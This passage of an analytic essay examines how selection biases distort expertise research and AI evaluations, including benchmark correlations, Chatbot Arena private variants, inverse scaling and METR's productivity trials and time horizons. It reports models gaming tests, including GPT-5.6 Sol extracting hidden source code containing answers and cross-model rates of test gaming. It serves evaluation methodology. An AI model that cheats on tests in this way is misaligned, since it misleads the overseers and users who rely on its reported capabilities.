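Chance is a much poorer explanation in sport and science, where the samples are far larger and the differences in early progress were about 0.4 standard deviations. Part of the reversal there may well be a real effect of starting broadly and progressing slowly. But the comparisons can't separate this effect from the others, because each would give the very best adults weaker early records than the adults just below them.

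### What the preprint adds

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on selection bias in expertise research, uses simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time to argue that selection alone can make early predictors weaken or reverse among world-class adults. The patterns depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. A reversal among champions is therefore weaker evidence that the route to excellence changes near the top. The preprint shows that selection could have produced the review's findings, but it does not establish that selection did produce them.

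According to the preprint, studying only successful people can also create misleading trade-offs, even when researchers select people on adult performance alone. For example, if two unrelated strengths each correlate 0.5 with adult performance, they correlate −0.29 with each other among the top 1% of adult performers. So if fast early progress and practice in several sports both helped athletes, elite athletes with slower early progress would tend to have practised more sports. Güllich and colleagues regard the connection between slow progress and broad practice as a sign that their findings are robust, but selection could have created some of that connection.

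Weak positive and weak negative effects can also look the same in elite samples, according to the preprint. In the normal model, correlations of +0.10 and −0.10 in the whole population shrink to about +0.03 and −0.03 among the top 1% of adults. A study would need about 8,000 elite performers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing either from zero, and few fields have that many.

### Predicting success and explaining it

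The review and its critics partly address different questions. The review compares the very best adults with adults who were almost as good, and looks at how they differed in youth. A coach choosing among children needs to know which of them are most likely to become the very best, and the early signs that predict this can be the opposite of those that distinguish the two groups of adults.

Suppose there are 1,000 early stars and 100,000 other children. Of the early stars, 200 become national-class adults and 50 become world-class. Of the others, 500 become national-class and 250 become world-class. Early stars then make up 29% of the national-class adults but only 17% of the world-class ones, so among elite adults, early success is associated with a lower adult level. But an early star has a 20% chance of becoming national-class, compared with 0.5% for another child, and a 5% chance of becoming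 world-class, compared with 0.25%. Early success raises the chance of the first result by a factor of 40 and the second by a factor of 20, and the negative association among elite adults appears only because the second factor is smaller.

The review's figures suggest that sport is like this. Junior and senior international medallists are nearly 90% different people, so the overlap is more than 10%. At least that share of junior medallists must go on to win senior medals. In the earlier illustration, only 0.6% of all young athletes reached a senior international championship, so at most 0.6% won a medal there. On those numbers, a junior medallist is at least 16 times as likely as another young athlete to become a senior medallist.

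This counts against the review's statement that top early performance is "not a sensible selection criterion" for finding future world-class performers. As Güllich and colleagues say, a programme that took only early stars would miss most future champions, but a programme of the same size that ignored early results would probably miss many more. They propose choosing children whose early performance is above average but not at the top, and who have practised considerably in several disciplines. To support that rule, they would have to show that such children succeed more often than early stars do, which they can't do by looking back from successful adults.

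The 41-fold advantage of junior internationals doesn't show how much early ability matters, because talent programmes give early winners better coaching and more competition, and some of them may succeed for that reason. The records of champions also can't show whether a particular child would do better by giving up two football sessions a week for tennis. Children who take up several sports may differ from the rest in family money, physical ability or freedom from pressure, and those who never became elite are missing from the comparison.

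Güllich and colleagues make a good case that most champions were not early stars. They also offer reasonable evidence, at least in sport and science, that the best adults started more slowly than those just below them. These findings are useful because much research on expertise compares experts with novices, as *Right-Tail Range Restriction* notes, and so reveals less about differences among experts. Nivard's simulation shows that a negative relation between early and adult performance among the elite is compatible with a positive one in the population, but it relies on an entry rule that the review's samples did not explicitly use. Neither side has established why the relation reversed. To find out, researchers would need records of the athletes and scientists who dropped out, including how they performed and practised before anyone knew who would succeed.

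## Which models and which scores are put forward

Records of champions leave out the competitors who did badly. AI researchers can often avoid this gap, because they can train thousands of models and keep the results of the bad ones. But their conclusions still depend on which models they compare and which scores they report.

### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data. Familiar data come from the same source as the training examples, while shifted data come from a different one, such as wildlife cameras in new places. Accuracy on familiar data is an early indicator here because a developer can measure it before release, whereas many of the cases a model handles in use are shifted.

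For each pair of data sets, the researchers trained many models on familiar examples, tested them on both sets and plotted one accuracy against the other. The models numbered more than 3,000 in all, from simple methods such as logistic regression to the most advanced neural networks of the time. Before fitting a straight line, the researchers converted each percentage into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% became 0 and 97.7% became 2. This keeps the results from bunching near 100%. The table gives R², the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

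| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | A later reconstruction of the same test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large set of photographs | A later reconstruction of the same test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
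| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Longer training, more training data or different settings usually moved a model along the line, not off it. The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images in which a model has to detect breast cancer that has spread. The shifted images came from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar images had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on the shifted ones.

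### How the choice of models can hide a trade-off

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined Camelyon17 more closely and found that higher familiar accuracy could go with lower shifted accuracy. They started with ten networks that the data set's makers had trained from different random starting points. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random starts for each length of training. This gave 1,000 models in ten families. In nearly every family, longer training raised familiar accuracy slightly and lowered shifted accuracy.

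Because familiar accuracy varied so little among these models, the researchers also trained 24,000 others with a method that pushes models to rely on different features of the images. These models covered a much wider range of familiar accuracy and made it easier to see that shifted accuracy first rose as familiar accuracy increased, then fell.

Teney and colleagues then showed how an analyst could miss this decline. They took the 1,000 ordinary models, kept only those with ten passes of training, and plotted all ten families together. The plot no longer showed a decline, but a nearly vertical band of models with almost the same familiar accuracy and very different shifted accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern in an earlier large study.

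Two choices hid the decline. Leaving out the shorter training runs removed most of the variation in familiar accuracy, an extreme case of range restriction. Pooling the families then made the remaining decline hard to see among the differences between them. If shifted accuracy falls by 2 points within each family, but the family averages range from 60% to 90%, a single plot of all the models will mostly show the gaps between families.

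This trade-off can arise when a feature that helps a model on some data misleads it on other data. Suppose most training photographs of one bird species have water in the background, most of another have land, and new photographs have the backgrounds swapped. A model that relies on the background will do better on photographs like those it was trained on and worse on the new ones. Longer training can strengthen that reliance.

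The researchers tested five more data sets, this time with ordinary training methods, and recorded accuracy on familiar and shifted data after every training pass. On four of the five, the two accuracies were inversely related to varying degrees. On a set of bird photographs and a set of research papers, they generally peaked at different stages of training. A developer that kept the version with the highest familiar score would have thrown away versions that did better on shifted data.

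The main findings of Miller and colleagues still hold despite these results. They also varied the length of training on five pairs of data sets, and the models stayed on the line, so missing checkpoints cannot explain the strong correlations there. Camelyon17 was already the clearest exception in their study.

Teney and colleagues also used a selective sample. Their clearest evidence on Camelyon17 comes from unusual models that few developers would release, and they chose the method's settings to get a wide range of accuracies on familiar data. Their results on the other data sets are better evidence about ordinary practice. Both studies measured the correlation in a pool of models that the researchers assembled, not in a sample of the models that developers release.

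### Agreement among the best few

People who choose or regulate AI systems mostly compare the strongest models, but claims that two benchmarks agree are usually based on a much wider range of models. Almost any reasonable benchmark will reflect the large difference in general ability between weak and strong models. The best few models differ little in ability, so factors specific to each benchmark, such as question style or luck, have more effect on their ranking.

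Under the normal model, agreement can disappear quickly. The first filter in the table keeps the models that scored highest on one benchmark, and the other two keep those with the highest average across both.

| Correlation across all models | Top 10% on the first benchmark | Top 10% by average | Top 1% by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.21 | −0.07 |

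The first row corresponds to the ImageNet result of Miller and colleagues, where the correlation is strong enough to persist even under severe selection. A correlation of 0.80 would satisfy many analysts, but it disappears among the top 1%. Selecting on the average weakens the correlation more, because a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another.

Disagreement between benchmarks among the top models can also be real. In the Camelyon17 experiment, the two accuracies rose together among the weaker models but diverged among those with the highest familiar accuracy, even in the full pool before any filtering. An analyst can distinguish a real trade-off from a selection effect by selecting models on the first benchmark alone and checking how their scores on the second change with their scores on the first. Under the normal model, this selection leaves the slope unchanged, so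 models with higher scores on the first benchmark still do better on the second, on average. If average scores on the second benchmark instead fall as scores on the first rise, the trade-off is probably real.

### The best of several noisy scores

Even if models are chosen fairly, the published scores may be a poor sample of those developers obtained. Every test score depends partly on luck. If a model with a true failure rate of 10% is tested on 900 safety prompts, the measured rate will vary between sets of prompts with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

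Suppose the true failure rates of a group of models average 10% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the measurement noise has the same standard deviation. Half the variance in the measured rates is then noise. If one model scores 7%, about half of its 3-point lead over the average is likely to be luck, so its expected rate on new prompts is 8.5%. Because of the same effect, called regression to the mean, a model that scores 13% has an expected rate of 11.5% next time, even if nobody has changed it.

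Reporting the best of several scores tends to overstate performance, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each on a separate set of 900 prompts. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the lowest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true rate, so the developer can expect to report a failure rate of about 8.5%. On new prompts, the chosen variant's expected failure rate is still 10%. The error comes entirely from selecting the lowest score, since each test is unbiased on its own.

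Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this bias is unavoidable whenever there are at least two variants and any noise. If F(x) is the chance that one score is at most x, then the chance that all N scores are at most x is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the best score is more likely than a single score to exceed x.

The bias grows slowly with the number of variants. It is smaller when the variants' errors are positively correlated, as they are to some extent if all the variants face the same prompts. If the ten variants' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the expected overestimate falls from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations.

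### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues focused mainly on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site.

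"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies privately tested many variants of their models on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 pairs of answers and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, all before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

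*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates how much a company could gain, but its figures have caused some confusion. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the description of the simulation gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original plot used an arbitrary spread of scores, which determined the size of the gain. This objection is sound, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27.

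Noise in the votes alone produces much less. Singh and colleagues put its standard deviation at about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. At that noise level, the expected overestimates for equally good variants are as follows.

| Equally good variants | Overestimate in standard deviations | Overestimate in points after 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 |
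| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 |

For 50 variants, Singh and colleagues estimate the effect of noise at 17.7 points, using an approximation that is somewhat too high for this number of variants, and LMArena estimates it at about 11. The estimates are not far apart, and an effect of either size could change the order of closely ranked models. A company with 27 equally good variants could expect to finish ahead of a rival whose only submission was 10 points better.

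The larger disagreement is about variants that really differ. In another example from the paper, the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant receives 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' approximation gives a gain of about 56 points, while an exact calculation gives about 47. About 43 of those are a real lead over the average variant, and only 4 are luck that new votes would remove.

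Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, while LMArena attributes any sizeable gain to a better model and argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. The 43 points are real for a person choosing a chatbot, provided that the company releases the same variant and the person's tastes resemble those of the voters. But they are misleading for comparing companies if one chose from 50 variants and the other submitted one. LMArena states that any company can submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, whereas Singh and colleagues argue that only a few companies knew they could.

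#### Two tests on the live site

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to LMArena without saying that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. As LMArena points out, the difference is within the expected noise, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. But noise alone is enough to cause the winner's curse. A company that always published the higher of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average.

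The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on some internal benchmarks. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Equally good versions would rarely score this far apart, so voters probably did prefer one of them. But the researchers describe these scores as the lowest and highest they obtained, so the true gap may well be smaller.

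#### What new votes can correct

LMArena argues that the bias from private testing quickly disappears because the site keeps collecting votes. If a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site plans to mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. How much this helps depends on whether the site keeps counting the old votes. After 2,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would score about 12 points too high. Pooling those votes with 2,000 new ones would still leave an expected error of 6 points, while using only the new votes would reduce it to zero.

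New votes cannot restore the scores that companies withdrew. The blogger Simon Willison objected that LMArena ignored this problem in its first replies on social media. He argued that if companies can submit dozens of models and quietly retract most of them, the public loses a useful sign of how well each company builds models in general.

A real lead on the site may also fail to carry over to other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of data from the site. Raising the share of this data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test in the style of the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the site itself.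 The result does show that closely related models can score very differently on one benchmark and almost the same on another.

### Choosing on one set of data and scoring on another

A common remedy for the winner's curse is to choose the winner on one set of data and score it on another. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related method for safety gates, programs that let an AI system's output through only when it seems reliable enough. An operator may want a statistical guarantee for each kind of case, such as each tool an AI agent can use. Rare kinds have too little data for their own guarantee, so a planning program has to merge some of them. The program rates each grouping by the share of traffic the gate could serve under a guarantee.

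In simulations, the program built eight candidate groupings and picked the one with the highest estimated share. When it picked the winner using the same data it had used to build the candidates, its estimate for the winner was too high by 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When it used held-out data instead, the estimate was too high by 0.05. Held-out data also led to better choices, with the winner falling short of the best available candidate by 0.034 on average instead of 0.072.

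Held-out data could not be expected to remove all the error, because the program still picked the highest of eight noisy estimates. An unbiased estimate for the winner requires a third set of data, and Priye and colleagues use a separate set to decide whether the gate qualifies for its guarantee.

They caution that their comparison was exploratory and did not isolate pure selection bias, since approximations in the rating and errors in the estimated rates also contributed. The candidates were ways of grouping cases rather than AI models, so 0.34 cannot be used to estimate how far AI companies overstate their models' scores. The fall from 0.34 to 0.05 is better evidence than either number alone, because both numbers came from the same simulated conditions.

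### Tasks chosen because larger models did worse

Analysts can also select a trend because it is striking. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes, all in the lowest category. In one winning task, a model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake.

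Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, a family of Google models, on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much computing power in training as any model in the contest. With PaLM included, performance kept falling as models got larger on only four tasks. On six others it fell and then rose, and on the last it rose steadily.

Regression to the mean would produce a change in this direction. If the organisers chose the 11 most striking declines out of 99, some would be large partly because of luck or quirks of the models tested, and a new family of models would tend to show smaller declines.

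Luck is unlikely to be the main explanation, however. The contest required at least 300 examples for each task, enough to keep the standard error of an accuracy score below 3 percentage points. The organisers also tested submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which contestants could not use to tune their tasks. Most of the winning tasks showed a decline in most families of models. These checks helped decide who won, but PaLM played no part in the selection. Its average accuracy on ten of the tasks also fell before it rose, which would be surprising if the original declines had been flukes.

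Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task". One winning entry inserted the word "not" into ordinary questions. Small models answer at random, medium-sized models answer as if the "not" were absent, and the largest models take it into account. Performance therefore falls below chance before it recovers. Wei and colleagues call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it directly.

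Their other results offer some support for this hypothesis. When they added one solved example to the prompt, all four remaining declines became flat or U-shaped, as we would expect if the models had been mistaking one task for another. But an example could help for other reasons. The hypothesis also doesn't predict how large a model must be before it recovers, so the four tasks without a recovery can't count against it.

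McKenzie and colleagues sorted the 11 tasks by likely cause and attributed only four to distractors. With PaLM, the decline persisted on two of those four and on two of the seven attributed to other causes. These are too few tasks to show whether distractors explain the recoveries.

Selection and distractors may both have contributed. Distractors could explain why performance on a task dips at some model size and later recovers. If many tasks follow this pattern, a contest for tasks with declining performance will select those in the dip at the time, which would explain why it found so many. The next, larger model will then do better on some of them, even if every measurement was exact.

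Wei and colleagues tested only four sizes of PaLM, and on many of the U-shaped tasks the largest model did no better than the smallest. An improvement after an alarming trend is therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse. McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern on a winning task that tested whether a model would obey an instruction to ignore any instructions in the text that followed. An analyst who had looked only at the smaller models would have been reassured.

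## Which tasks, participants and runs are counted

A study can mislead even if it tests one AI model and reports every score, because the tasks, people and runs in it may differ from the ones it is meant to describe. Random assignment makes two groups within a study comparable, but it doesn't affect who or what enters the study. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, ran into this problem when it repeated a trial of how AI affects how fast software developers work.

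### Two trials with software developers

For the first trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers listed tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI.

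The researchers had the developers define their tasks in advance so they could compare how long the tasks took with and without AI. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, but AI can raise both without any gain in useful work, for instance by writing longer code. The researchers defined the effect of AI as the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus 1, so −50% means that tasks take half as long with AI.

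Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would shorten them by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up.

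METR nonetheless thinks these estimates probably understate the gain. By late 2025 many developers were using coding agents, programs that can edit files and run code with little supervision. More of them refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One reported not submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

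### Why random assignment does not bring the missing tasks back

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take the same time without AI. AI adds 10% to the time for 60 of them and cuts the time for the other 40 by 40%. The average change in time is (60 × 10 − 40 × 40)/100, or −10%. If the developer withholds 35 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the average over the remaining 65 is (60 × 10 − 5 × 40)/65, or about +6%, so AI appears to slow the developer down.

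Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of the 6% loss on the 65 submitted tasks. The other 35 tasks are never randomized, so a larger trial would only estimate that same loss more precisely.

If u is the effect of AI on a task and s is the chance that the developer submits it, the average effect among submitted tasks is the average of u plus a bias, which equals the covariance of u and s divided by the average of s. The bias is zero when u and s are uncorrelated. In the example, the covariance is 0.105 and the average chance of submission is 0.65, which gives a bias of 16 percentage points. The same formula applies to refusals, with developers in place of tasks.

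METR's trial does not show how large the bias was. The survey shows how many developers withheld tasks but not how many tasks they withheld, and nobody timed the missing ones. The table shows what the real average for the new developers would be under various assumptions, if all tasks were equally long and the −4% estimate were correct for the submitted tasks.

| Share of tasks withheld | AI cuts their time by 20% | By 50% | By 80% |
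|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6% | −9% | −12% |
| 20% | −7% | −13% | −19% |
| 35% | −10% | −20% | −31% |

METR argues that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The top row supports this, since the real saving stays modest even if AI is extremely helpful on the withheld tasks. But leaving out even a few tasks can bias the result substantially if they are long. Suppose a developer has ten 2-hour tasks that AI doesn't affect and one 20-hour task that it reduces to 2 hours. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%, but a trial without the long task would find no saving.

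METR's argument also depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. They withheld tasks because they expected AI to help with them, but developers in the first trial had expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. If developers overestimate every saving by a similar amount, though, they will still withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. METR's view that the true speed-up is larger than its estimate is therefore plausible, but the trial can't confirm it. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown.

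### Selection after randomisation

Some developers dropped tasks after those tasks had been randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. According to METR, they were less likely to complete a task if they could not use AI for it, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Dropping tasks at this stage can make the comparison unfair, because the two groups of tasks may no longer be similar. Withholding a task before assignment changes which tasks the result describes, but the comparison between the two groups remains fair.

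To see how, suppose AI has no effect on speed. Each group starts with 50 easy tasks that take 2 hours each and 50 hard tasks that take 10. Developers with AI finish all 100 tasks, averaging 6 hours per task. Developers without AI finish all the easy tasks but only 20 of the hard ones, so they average about 4.3 hours (300 hours over 70 tasks). AI appears to make tasks take 40% longer because the analyst has kept only completed tasks. Completion is a collider here, since it depends on both the difficulty of the task and the result of the coin flip.

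An analyst can reduce this bias by comparing tasks that developers had expected to take equally long, as Becker and colleagues did in the first trial. This helps only to the extent that the forecasts reflect real difficulty. METR judged the dropped tasks a smaller problem than the refusals and withheld tasks. It also noted a problem with the recorded times, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

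### Later estimates of the speed-up

Researchers can prevent developers from withholding tasks by giving everyone the same task. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

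Nobody in either group had to work without AI. But the result compares two models on one task, so it gives no estimate of how much either model helps compared with no AI, or how much Fable 5 would help a developer in an ordinary week.

Records of everyday use are selected differently. A study on METR's list of research notes looked for an upper limit on productivity gains in 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent. Such transcripts cover only work that people chose to do with AI, which is probably where it helps them most. They also include work that people would have skipped if AI had not made it quick, and saving ten hours on such a task is worth less than ten hours. In its survey, METR (2026) therefore asked about the value of the work separately from its speed.

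Surveys can reach people who would refuse to join a trial, but the answers may be far from the truth. METR examined research at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff there estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, its models appeared to be improving 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). These numbers measure different things, because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence and warned that the index might overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

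METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't fully check the assessment.

### Three time horizons for one model

The choice of which runs to count can change a result even more than the choice of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate it, METR runs a model on software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

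In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such runs.

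| How METR scores a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below Mythos Preview if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success.

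METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

### What happens when evaluators discard runs

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated can bias the results, even though those runs don't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. A model is probably more likely to cheat when it can't find an honest solution, and models differ in how readily they cheat and how good they are at finding loopholes. An evaluator who keeps only honest runs is therefore selecting on a variable that depends on both the difficulty of the task and the model.

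Suppose a model could solve a long task honestly in 30 of 100 runs, but it cheats in 60 runs and cheating always earns a pass. If it cheats only after failing to find an honest solution, all 60 come from the 70 runs it couldn't solve honestly. If it cheats at random, about 18 of the 60 come from runs it could have solved honestly.

| Scoring rule | Score if the model cheats only when stuck | Score if it cheats at random |
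|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 30% | 12% |
| Cheating runs discarded | 75% | 30% |
| Cheating counts as success | 90% | 72% |

The honest success rate is 30% in both columns. Discarding the runs with cheating gives that rate if the model cheats at random, but more than double that rate if it cheats only when stuck. Counting those runs as failures gives a rate that is too low in the first case and correct in the second. We can't tell from the data which column is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how a run with cheating would have ended without it.

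This matters most on long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, and a strong model's time horizon depends heavily on its results on the longest tasks. METR found that discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. That leaves little data to constrain the fitted curve, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

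Discarding runs also makes models hard to compare. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured how often models gamed a test instead of doing the task, and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If evaluators discarded such runs in a similar test, they would judge GPT-6.2 Astra on nearly all of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash on little more than a third.

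Each scoring rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model, as it now behaves, finishes a task by permitted means, which is what matters to an employer who rejects dishonest work. Counting it as success measures how often the model can pass the test by any means. That may be relevant to whether it could defeat other automatic checks, but the 270-hour figure then partly reflects weak tests and is no longer a good guide to the length of work the model can do. Discarding the runs that involved cheating is meant to estimate how the model would perform if it did not cheat, but this works only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

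Evaluators would have to close the loopholes and run the model again to answer that last question directly. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might change the score without any change in ability. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours both count any cheating that METR missed as honest success. METR says it might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults.

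### Which human attempts count

METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), it averages only the successful attempts. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in 3 and 5 hours, and the other two give up after 10. The average is 4 hours because it leaves out the two 10-hour attempts.

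ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. The growth rate could be distorted if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, since this would affect long tasks more than short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

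### Tasks that a program can grade

Most benchmarks include only tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones of real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. Those data are probably selected too, because employees choose which tasks to give to an AI system.

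METR has found some support for Naam's first point. It acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents perform substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR has since widened its choice of tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

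METR's updated time horizon plot includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon can't describe both these tasks and the ones where growth is exponential, and the exponential trend may be a poor guide to progress on tasks like these.

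### Audits that look only at failures

Automatic grading can also be wrong on the tasks it does cover. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and its solution has to pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

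They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name not given in the description, and so rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

The audit is good evidence that flawed problems caused many of the recorded failures. But the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because overly strict tests cause failures and are therefore more common in a sample of failures. The audit examined 138 of the 500 problems and found flaws in about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. It did not examine the other 362.

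An audit that checks only failures cannot find tests that are too lenient, because it never examines wrong solutions that pass. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems and none of the 82 flawed ones. Removing those 82 raises its score from 80% to 96%. If 40 of the 400 passes were wrong solutions, the correct score would be 360 out of 418, or 86%. The original score would have been 6 points too low, and the audited score 10 points too high.

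Such an audit also misses problems that a model solved because the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning showed that it had memorised the project's release notes. If o3 had memorised the answer to a flawed problem and solved it every time, the problem would not have been among the 138. OpenAI had to search the whole benchmark separately for memorised answers, and found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce some original solutions or problem details.

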